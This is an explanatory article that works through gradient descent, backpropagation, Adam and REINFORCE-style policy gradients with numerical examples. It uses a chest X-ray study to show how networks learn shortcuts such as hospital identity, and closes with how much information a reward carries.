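# How gradient descent and reinforcement learning change a neural network to earn more reward

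## How a network's parameters are adjusted to raise a score

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs useful. Almost all current systems use gradient descent for this search. A computer calculates how a score would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. The score comes from examples with known answers in supervised learning, and from grades on the network's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all trained in one or both of these ways.

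A very small network can illustrate what parameters do. It takes an input x and computes two intermediate values, max(0, a₁x + b₁) and max(0, a₂x + b₂). The output is c₁ times the first, plus c₂ times the second, plus d, so the network has seven parameters. With a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and the rest set to zero, the network computes the absolute value of x, turning both 4 and −4 into 4. Changing only c₂ to −1 makes the same formula return x unchanged. Large networks work on the same principle with far more parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, reports that the largest version of its language model DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one word or word-piece.

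### One parameter, worked through

The quantity that training tries to improve is the objective. Engineers write it either as a loss, where lower is better, or as a score, where higher is better. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the objective rises when that parameter goes up and the others stay put. For a score, the update is:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient

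The learning rate is a positive number, usually small, that sets how far a step goes. The update rule for a loss differs only in using a minus sign instead of a plus sign, so lowering a loss L produces the same steps as raising the score −L.

In an example with a single parameter w, the loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, and w starts at 0. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 3), which is −6 at the start, so the loss falls as w rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new w is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. Maximising the reward −(w − 3)² gives the same steps. Its slope at the start is +6, and adding 0.1 × 6 also moves w to 0.6. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so w reaches about 2.68 after ten steps and 2.97 after twenty. With a learning rate of 1.1, every step overshoots 3 and lands 1.2 times as far away on the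 other side.

| Step | w, learning rate 0.1 | Loss | w, learning rate 1.1 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | 6.6 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 3.69 | −1.32 | 18.66 |
| 3 | 1.464 | 2.36 | 8.184 | 26.87 |

Cauchy proposed gradient descent in *Méthode générale pour la résolution des systèmes d’équations simultanées* (1847) for use in astronomy, where computing an orbit meant solving many equations in six unknowns. He squared the equations' errors, added them into one quantity u, and looked for a way to reduce u. If X, Y, Z and so on are the slopes of u with respect to the unknowns, and each unknown moves by −θ times its own slope, then u changes to approximately u − θ(X² + Y² + Z² + …). Squares are never negative, so u decreases as long as θ (now called the learning rate) is small enough for the approximation to hold.

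The table shows one case that meets that proviso and one that doesn't. At w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, Cauchy's formula predicts a drop of 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, and the actual drop is 3.24. At a learning rate of 1.1, it predicts a drop of 39.6 from a loss of only 9, and the loss actually rises.

How small the learning rate must be depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The slope of (w − 3)² changes by 2 for each unit of w. On a bowl-shaped loss like this one, steps diverge once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, so the limit for (w − 3)² is a learning rate of 1. Engineers mostly don't have to stay well under the corresponding limit when training real networks. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) ran gradient descent on three network designs at a range of learning rates and measured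 the curvature in the sharpest direction. The curvature typically rose to the limit and stayed near it, without causing training to diverge.

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) offers an explanation, based on a formal derivation that is not yet a rigorous proof. When the curvature passes the limit, the parameters start to bounce between the walls of a narrow valley in the loss. The bouncing pushes them towards a wider part of the valley, where the curvature is lower and the swings shrink. Averaged over the swings, the parameters drift downhill while staying in regions flat enough for the learning rate. So the learning rate affects which solution training reaches as well as how fast, although it isn't part of the score.

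Training at the largest scale can still go wrong. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden spikes in the loss, and returning to an earlier state of the model stopped them only temporarily. The engineers kept training stable by changing how the network routes text among its parts and by capping extreme internal values, but the company says it does not fully understand why these changes work.

### What a local step can find

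The gradient gives the slopes only at the current parameters. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has two valleys. The bottom of one is near w = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29, and the bottom of the other is near w = −1.04, where the loss is about −0.31. Small steps from w = 0.5 lead to the first and stop there because the slope is zero. Small steps from w = −0.5 lead to the second, which is better, but the procedure does not compare the two. Lemaréchal (2012) points out in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method* that Cauchy's sum of squares can also have valleys that are not the lowest, and that the follow-up paper in which Cauchy promised more detail does not seem to exist.

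Gradient descent also cannot make progress where the score is flat. Suppose the score is 1 when w rounds to 3 and 0 otherwise. At w = 0, a small change to w leaves the score at 0, so the slope and the update are both zero, even though w = 3 would score higher. Many real goals, such as producing a valid proof, are either met or not, so reinforcement learning needs a way around this problem, which the next part discusses.

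A language model's loss is an average over trillions of words, so computing its exact gradient at every step is impractical. Engineers estimate the gradient from a random sample instead, which makes the slopes noisy. In the one-parameter example, suppose there are two training examples with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 5)². Their average is (w − 3)² + 4, which has the same slopes as before. At w = 0 the slopes of the two examples are −2 and −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, a computer that picks one example at random moves w by either 0.2 or 1.0. Each step is too small or too large, but the average is 0.6, the same as the step from the exact gradient. If the learning rate stays fixed, w keeps fluctuating around 3. If it shrinks as 1/(2n) at step n, w equals the running average of the targets (1 or 5) drawn so far, which converges to 3.

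Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved the general result behind this. They showed how to find the input at which an unknown increasing function takes a chosen value, using only measurements with random error. One application was a biological test in which the experimenter sets a level and sees only whether there was a response. To find the level at which half of subjects respond, the experimenter lowers it after each response, raises it after each failure to respond, and makes the changes progressively smaller. This converges if the sizes of the changes add up without limit but their squares have a finite sum. Sizes proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of the trial, meet both conditions. Gradient descent on noisy slopes is the same method, with the slope of a loss as the unknown function and zero as the chosen value.

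The theorem assumes bounded noise and, in effect, a loss with a single valley. A neural network's loss isn't guaranteed to meet these conditions, so Robbins and Monro's result gives a reason to expect sampling to work but doesn't prove that it will. Practitioners also follow the theorem's conditions on the learning rate less strictly. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 94.4 million per update, for a total of roughly 350,000 updates or somewhat more. The learning rate rose to 0.0002, stayed there for most of the run and ended at 0.00002, which is small but not zero. For most parameters, DeepSeek also mixed each gradient with a running total of earlier ones, evened out the result so that no single direction dominated, and shrank the parameters slightly at every step. The procedure still ends by taking the old parameters and subtracting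 the learning rate times a direction computed from gradients.

### Policies, rewards and graders

To get around a flat score, the network can choose at random, with probabilities that its parameters control. It computes a number called a logit for each option. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The probabilities always add up to one, and raising one logit lowers the probability of every other option.

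A network used in this way is a policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that assigns to each situation a probability distribution over the available actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The reward is the number that the grader computes for a rollout. The objective is the expected reward, the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is.

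The expected reward has a slope even though each individual grade is all or nothing. In the example with three options, suppose the grader gives 1 for the second option and 0 for the others. The expected reward is then 0.245, and raising the second logit from 1 to 1.1 increases it to 0.264. Because this average changes smoothly with the parameters, gradient ascent can increase it. Estimating the slope from a handful of graded attempts requires a further technique, the policy gradient. However, an option the policy never tries never receives a grade, no matter how good it is.

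A language model's options are the tokens in its vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and a rollout as a whole response, up to the marker that ends it or a maximum length. Typically every token but the last gets a reward of zero, so a model may write several thousand tokens of reasoning and receive a single score at the end.

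Yang and colleagues classify graders by the source of the score. Some are reward models, networks trained on comparisons in which people or other models picked the better of two answers. Others are fixed rules, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs tests on code. A language model can also judge answers directly. For tasks that no simple rule can check, DeepSeek had V4 itself grade attempts during training, following written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved its grading along with its answers.

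### From predicting text to earning reward

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains, continues the same training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning comes last. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that fine-tuning raises the probability of answers somebody else supplied, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it generated. Developers can vary this order. DeepSeek, for example, put separate copies of V4 through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained one final model to match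 them all. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment that they can test or go back to.

Every stage uses the same kind of update, and the designer's intentions are not an input to it. If the designer of the worked example had wanted w to end up at 5 but typed 3 by mistake, every number in the table would be the same. In the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the training after pretraining as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. That aim can affect the parameters only through the examples people choose and the grades that graders give. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 why its model GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than an earlier one, it pointed to changes of this sort, from the make-up of the pretraining data to the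 grading during reinforcement learning.

Even a score without mistakes can fail to determine how a network will behave in new situations. For example, if the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², any two parameters that add up to 3 are perfect. Gradient descent with small steps ends at (1.5, 1.5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2.5, 0.5) if it starts from (2, 0). Both results have the same loss, but they behave differently in a new situation where only w₁ matters. A language model has billions of parameters and meets many situations that no grader scored. If training adjusts the parameters using only the computed score, what does a network learn when that score differs from what the designer wants?

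## A classifier trained on labelled examples

Supervised learning is the simplest case, because every training example comes with its right answer. A network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox might produce the logits 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as in the earlier example. A person has labelled the photograph "dog", so training should raise the probability of dog from 0.245.

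The usual objective is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled option. Its negative is a loss called cross-entropy. The full formula multiplies each option's log-probability by its label (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), adds up the results and reverses the sign. Here the loss is −log 0.245, or 1.408. It would be zero if the network gave "dog" a probability of 1.

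To find the slopes, write the log-probability of "dog" in terms of the logits z:

log p(dog) = z(dog) − log(e^z(cat) + e^z(dog) + e^z(fox))

The slope of the first term is 1 for the dog logit and 0 for the others, which are the labels. The slope of the second term for any logit is e raised to that logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each logit, which is the softmax probability. So the slope for each logit is its label minus its probability. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1, treating the logits for now as if they were parameters.

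| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope (label − probability) | −0.665 | 0.755 | −0.090 |
| Logit after | 1.335 | 1.755 | −0.090 |
| Probability after | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.408 to 0.596. Most of the probability that "dog" gains comes from "cat", because the network had wrongly given "cat" the most. A second step would raise the probability of "dog" to 0.722. The slopes shrink as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, but they never reach zero, so training keeps changing the network slightly even on examples it already gets right. The label also shows which way to move all three logits, whichever animal the network would have picked, which is information the same network wouldn't get from reward alone.

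### Passing the slopes back through the layers

In a real network, training can change the logits only by changing the parameters that produce them. Suppose the photograph is a single number, x = 2. The network first computes two hidden values, h₁ = max(0, a₁x) and h₂ = max(0, a₂x), with a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, so both equal 1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden values. The cat logit is 2h₁ + 0h₂, the dog logit is 0h₁ + 1h₂ and the fox logit is 0h₁ + 0h₂, so the logits are again 2, 1 and 0. The network has eight parameters: a₁, a₂ and the six weights in these sums.

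Backpropagation computes all eight slopes by working from the output towards the input. It starts with the slopes for the logits, which are −0.665 for cat, 0.755 for dog and −0.090 for fox. The slope for a weight is the slope for the logit it feeds times the hidden value it multiplies. Both hidden values are 1, so both weights into each logit have the same slope as that logit.

The slope for a hidden value is a sum over the logits, each logit's slope times the weight that connects them. For h₁ this is 2 × (−0.665) = −1.33, because h₁ supports only the wrong answer "cat". For h₂ it is 1 × 0.755 = 0.755, because h₂ supports "dog". Multiplying by the input, 2, gives slopes of −2.66 for a₁ and 1.51 for a₂. (If one of the max functions had returned zero because its input was negative, it would have blocked the slope, and the parameter behind it would not have moved for this example.)

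With a learning rate of 0.1, a₁ falls to 0.234, a₂ rises to 0.651, and each of the six weights moves by a tenth of its slope. The new probabilities are 0.304 for "cat", 0.564 for "dog" and 0.132 for "fox". The probability of "fox" rises even though its logit falls slightly, because the "cat" logit falls much further.

In a network with more layers, the same two multiplications repeat once per layer, reusing the slopes just computed. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the network to measure the effect would instead take one run per parameter for every update.

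Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described this procedure and showed that it could train hidden units, which sit between input and output and have no target values in the training data. They credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently finding variants. In one experiment, a network learned facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The inputs were a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the target was the matching relative. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the remaining four right.

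The inputs had a separate on-off unit for each person and no information about nationality, generation or branch of the family. Yet of the six hidden units that received the person's identity, one came to distinguish English from Italian people, another to represent generation, and another to represent branch. Gradient descent produced these features, without anyone specifying them, because they helped reduce the error, and in this case they happened to be the ones a person would have picked.

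Rumelhart and colleagues used squared error, where most classifiers now use cross-entropy. The difference matters most when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose an output should be 1 and is 0.001. Their units used an S-shaped function, which makes the slope of the squared error with respect to the unit's input only about 0.001 in size, so the mistake barely changes the weights. With cross-entropy, the slope is 0.999 in size. They also found that training rarely got stuck in a valley much worse than the best one, and that this happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Extra connections seemed to provide paths around the barriers.

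### Batches and Adam

In the family-tree experiment, the computer added up the slopes from every training example before each change to the weights. Engineers instead use a random sample, called a mini-batch. In the earlier example with targets 1 and 5, the slope from a single random example is 4 too high or 4 too low. The typical error falls with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the work per update only halves the error, from 1 with 16 examples to 0.5 with 64.

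*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of thumb from this for plain gradient descent. If the batch grows fourfold, doubling the learning rate keeps the random part of each step the same size.

Most large networks train with a refinement of the plain update. The best known is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to give every parameter its own step size. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares. When a new slope g arrives, the default settings give:

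new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

The parameter then moves by the learning rate times m/√v, uphill for a score and downhill for a loss. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. On the nth update, Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ⁿ and v by 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times too long. Adam also adds a tiny constant to √v to prevent division by zero.

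In the two-layer network, the slope for a₁ was −2.66 and the slope for each fox weight was −0.090, so plain gradient descent moves a₁ about thirty times as far as each fox weight. On the first Adam step, m/√v is −1 for all of them, so they all move by the learning rate, which is 0.001 by default. After that, the step length depends on how consistent the slopes are. If a parameter's second slope equals its first, it moves by the full learning rate again. If the second slope has the same size but the opposite sign, the parameter moves a nineteenth as far. Multiplying the loss by 100 changes almost nothing, since m and √v both grow a hundredfold. Kingma and Ba's guarantee, like Robbins and Monro's theorem, assumes a loss with a single valley, so Kingma and Ba relied on experiments for neural networks.

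AdamW, a version that also shrinks the parameters a little at every step, became the standard for language models. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives, often claiming that they train models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW after tuning each one carefully, and found smaller gains. The best methods were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Improving only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe doubled its speed, so some of the claimed gains probably came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW.

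The advantage seems to return with very large batches. On models of up to 72 billion parameters, Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while two other optimizers, Muon and SOAP, still worked well at 100 million tokens per update. Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit and evens out its update, as described earlier for DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a later model in batches of 100.6 million tokens, with Muon for most of the weight matrices and AdamW for parameters that do not form matrices.

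### Predicting the next token

Pretraining a language model uses the same update as the animal classifier. The options are the tokens in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the label is the actual next token. If that token is "dog", the slope for the logit of "dog" is 1 minus its probability, and the slope for every other token's logit is minus that token's probability. Backpropagation then uses these slopes to compute the slope for each parameter.

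Every position in the text has its own label, so one document supplies many examples. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) write out the loss for supervised fine-tuning of a language model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their product is 0.04 and the loss is 0.693 + 2.303 + 0.223 = 3.219, the same as −log 0.04. The second token contributes most of the loss and most of the pressure to change the network. Pretraining uses the same formula on ordinary text.

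Developers also report this loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. In the example, the average loss is 1.073 and the perplexity is 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI companies. He describes modern AI as mostly using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

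In pretraining, the label is what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. If a document gives the wrong year for a battle, that year is the label, and the update raises its probability just as it would if the year were correct.

### The right answer without the reasons

Even a correct label identifies only the right answer, not the evidence that should lead to it. Suppose a network computes a logit for pneumonia from two features of a chest X-ray: a shadow on the lung and a metal marker that staff at a particular hospital place in the corner of the image. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each has a weight that starts at 0. For an image with both features and the label "pneumonia", the network's probability is 0.5, so the slope is 0.5 for both weights. The calculation does not use the medical meaning of the shadow. Over many images, the weights depend on how well each feature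 predicts the labels. A reward can leave the same ambiguity, as it did for an agent trained to play the game CoinRun.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in a real classifier. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They took a network with about seven million parameters, already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further with cross-entropy and mini-batch gradient descent. At NIH and Mount Sinai, they trained and tested on different patients, and stopped training when performance on a third group of patients stopped improving. They kept all the Indiana images for an outside test.

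The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The pneumonia rates help to explain the gap. In the data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had the label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues ranked the combined test images using only each hospital's rate, and this scored 0.861. Using the hospital's rate also lowers the cross-entropy loss. A network that predicts the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% for every NIH and Mount Sinai image has an average loss of 0.331. Predicting 34.2% for Mount Sinai images and 1.2% for NIH images cuts the loss by about a third, to 0.224, without using any evidence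 from the lungs.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated emergency-department scans from inpatient scans without error. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours.

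None of this proves that the pneumonia classifier relied on which hospital a patient came from, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half of each set from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of the patients. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals and trained a new network on each set.

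| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict pneumonia, the networks did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. As the hospital became a better predictor, scores rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital as a clue. It is less certain that the clue made them worse at reading lungs. The Indiana scores fell, but only 39 of the Indiana images had pneumonia, and the margins of error are wide.

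The original classifier had also learned something about lungs. It scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when tested on each training hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either. Much of the drop from 0.931 therefore occurred because the original test mixed patients from two hospitals with very different disease rates, which made the classifier look better at diagnosis than it was. Keeping the test patients out of the training data could not reveal this, because they came from the same two hospitals.

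Software extracted the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility. This and the hospital's sicker patients probably raised the pneumonia rate there. The network was learning to predict whether a radiologist would mention pneumonia, which isn't quite the same as whether the patient had it.

Later classifiers have also lost accuracy on new data from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on its original set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The drop alone doesn't show that the network learned a shortcut, since the patients may have changed.

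Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube and score well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. The network would then miss patients arriving in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis and don't have a tube yet.

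## The same classifier trained on reward alone

Suppose the animal classifier is given the same photograph and outputs the same probabilities, 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "fox", but the training procedure has no label. The network samples one answer according to its probabilities, and a grader returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the sample is "cat" and the grade is 0, the grade shows that "cat" is wrong but not whether "dog" or "fox" is right.

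Researchers call a label instructive feedback and a reward evaluative feedback. A label gives the correct answer whichever answer the network picked, while a reward rates only the picked answer. A reward of 0.7 for one answer doesn't show whether another would have earned 0.9, so the network has to try other answers too.

### Turning a grade into a slope

The objective is now the expected reward, the sum of each answer's probability p(k) times its reward r(k). The rewards don't change when the parameters do, so:

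slope of expected reward = sum over k of r(k) × slope of p(k)

Using this formula directly would take a grade for every possible answer, and the procedure has a grade for only one. An identity from calculus gets around this. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so:

slope of p(k) = p(k) × slope of log p(k)

Putting this into the first formula gives:

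slope of expected reward = sum over k of p(k) × r(k) × slope of log p(k)

Each term now has the weight p(k), the probability that the network samples that answer. The sum is therefore an average over the network's own samples, and a single sample gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. Belomestny and colleagues call this "log-derivative trick" one of the field's basic tools.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of training rules on this identity and named it REINFORCE. The update is:

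new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × (reward − baseline) × slope of log p(sampled answer)

The baseline is a reference level for the reward, set to zero for now. Williams proved that the average of this update is the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. Methods that estimate this gradient from samples are called policy gradient methods.

The last factor is the slope that supervised learning computes, with the sampled answer in place of the label. Backpropagation carries it through the layers as before. If the network samples "dog", the reward is 1 and the update is the same as the supervised one, which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.551 at a learning rate of 1. If it samples "cat" or "fox", the reward is 0 and the weights don't change.

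The network samples "dog" 24.5% of the time, so the average update is 0.245 times the supervised update. For any set of rewards, the expected slope for the logit of class k is p(k) × (reward of k − average reward), which gives the same numbers here.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised slope | −0.665 | 0.755 | −0.090 |
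| Expected slope from reward | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| Probability after one supervised step | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |
| Probability after one expected reward step | 0.596 | 0.311 | 0.093 |

Three more expected steps raise the probability of "dog" to 0.396, 0.499 and 0.603, so training on reward takes four steps to pass the probability that training on the label reached in one. The gap is much wider when the network is confidently wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, the supervised slope for its logit is 0.999 and the expected slope from reward is about 0.001. Squared error also gives a very small slope in this case, as the previous section showed.

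The update uses the reward as a number and takes slopes only of the network's log-probabilities. The grader can therefore be a program that runs tests, a person pressing a button or the score counter of a video game. Williams's method requires only the network's output probabilities to be smooth, so it can be used for goals that are either met or not.

It also means that the update contains no information about why an answer earned its grade. Suppose a faulty grader gives 1 to "cat" and 0 to the others. The expected slopes are then 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060, and training strengthens "cat" by the same arithmetic. It strengthens "cat" faster than it strengthened "dog", because the network samples "cat" more often and so receives the mistaken reward more often.

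### Baselines and noise

The average update over many samples can be correct even when the update from each sample is far off. The baseline reduces this noise. Subtracting a fixed number b from every reward changes the average update by −b times the sum of p(k) × slope of log p(k). By the identity above, that sum is the slope of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its slope is zero and the average update stays the same. Williams's theorem allows any baseline that does not depend on which answer the network sampled.

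A natural choice of baseline is the average reward, which is 0.245 here. Subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage, which is 0.755 for "dog" and −0.245 for the other two answers. The table shows how much each possible sample changes the cat, dog and fox logits with a learning rate of 1.

| Sampled answer | Chance | No baseline | Baseline of 0.245 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.665 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.082, 0.060, 0.022 |
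| Dog | 0.245 | −0.665, 0.755, −0.090 | −0.502, 0.570, −0.068 |
| Fox | 0.090 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.163, 0.060, −0.223 |
| Average | | −0.163, 0.185, −0.022 | −0.163, 0.185, −0.022 |

With the baseline, wrong answers also produce an update. After a failed "cat", the logits of both "dog" and "fox" rise, since the grade doesn't distinguish between them. The baseline also cuts the variance of the updates (their average squared distance from their mean), summed over the three logits, by about half.

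The effect is far larger if the grader gives a reward of 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one. The ranking of the answers and the average update stay the same, but without a baseline, sampling "cat" lowers the logit of "dog" by 2.45, and sampling "dog" raises it by 8.31. A single update typically differs from the average of 0.185 by about 4.6. Subtracting a baseline of 10.245 from the reward gives exactly the values in the right-hand column of the table again.

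This noise can also decide which answer the network settles on. Suppose the grader gives 1 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat" and 0 for "fox". On average the update favours "dog". But without a baseline, each time the network samples "cat", the update makes "cat" more likely. One such step at a learning rate of 1 cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.245 to 0.199. A run of "cat" samples can make "dog" so rare that the network practically stops trying it. Williams describes a simple two-option version of REINFORCE that mathematicians had shown always settles on one option, with some chance of settling on the worse one even though its average movement is towards the better. He compares it to a random walk that leans one way but stops for good at whichever end it reaches first.

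With two options and fixed positive rewards, any baseline between the two rewards removes the problem, because every update then makes the better option more likely. Williams's theory gave no general rule for choosing a baseline, but he reported strong experimental support for one that tracks recent rewards. Language-model developers often sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, does this.

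### Answers the network never tries

A policy gradient can directly reinforce only what the network samples. This hardly matters with three animals, because the right answer comes up about once in four attempts. But an untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens samples the right token about once in 100,000 attempts, so a batch of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing it. If every attempt earns 0 and the baseline is also 0, every update is zero and the network makes no progress, as happened with gradient descent on the flat score at the start.

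An unsampled answer can gain probability indirectly in two ways. The first is elimination, as when a failed "cat" raised "dog" in the table. This works only if the baseline is above the reward for wrong answers, and it helps little with 100,000 alternatives because the gain is spread over all of them. The second is generalisation. The network uses the same parameters for every photograph, so a reward for recognising one dog can raise the probability of "dog" for another photograph. Developers can also start from a network that already succeeds sometimes, which is a large part of why language models go through pretraining, and often fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

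Exploration means trying options that don't currently look best. In REINFORCE it comes from the randomness of the policy, which shrinks as training succeeds. Once "cat" has a probability of 0.99, the network picks a different label only about once in a hundred attempts. A common remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Belomestny and colleagues note that this encourages exploration and lowers the risk of settling early on a poor choice. However, the bonus also changes the objective, and if it is too large, the policy keeps spreading its probability across labels when it should favor one.

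Sampling also affects which of several equally good answers the network comes to favor. Suppose the grader gives 1 for both "cat" and "dog", perhaps because it only checks whether the answer is a common pet. The average reward is 0.910, and the expected slopes are 0.060 for "cat", 0.022 for "dog" and −0.082 for "fox". The slope for "cat" is almost three times the slope for "dog" because the network already assigned "cat" a higher probability.

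An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that something similar happens to language models in reinforcement learning. A model may have a quick habit of matching problems to familiar solutions, and a more general way of thinking that it rarely uses. If the habit earns the reward often enough, training strengthens it, and the model uses the general method even less. The essay suggests this may be why models that excel in coding competitions leave foreseeable bugs in larger projects. It doesn't test the idea, but by the arithmetic above, training does favour the more common of two equally rewarded methods.

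### How much information a reward carries

The essay also estimates how much information, in bits, one example can provide under each kind of feedback. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that had probability p provides −log₂ p bits. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most the entropy of the outcome, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing.

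For the photograph, the label "dog" supplies 2.03 bits and a grade supplies 0.80 bits on average. For an untrained network with 100,000 options, the label supplies 16.6 bits and a grade about 0.0002, because the network's failure is almost certain in advance. A grade is most informative when the chance of passing is one half, which is one reason to give a model tasks near the limit of its ability. This also helps explain why programs that learn by playing against themselves do well, since their opponent is always evenly matched.

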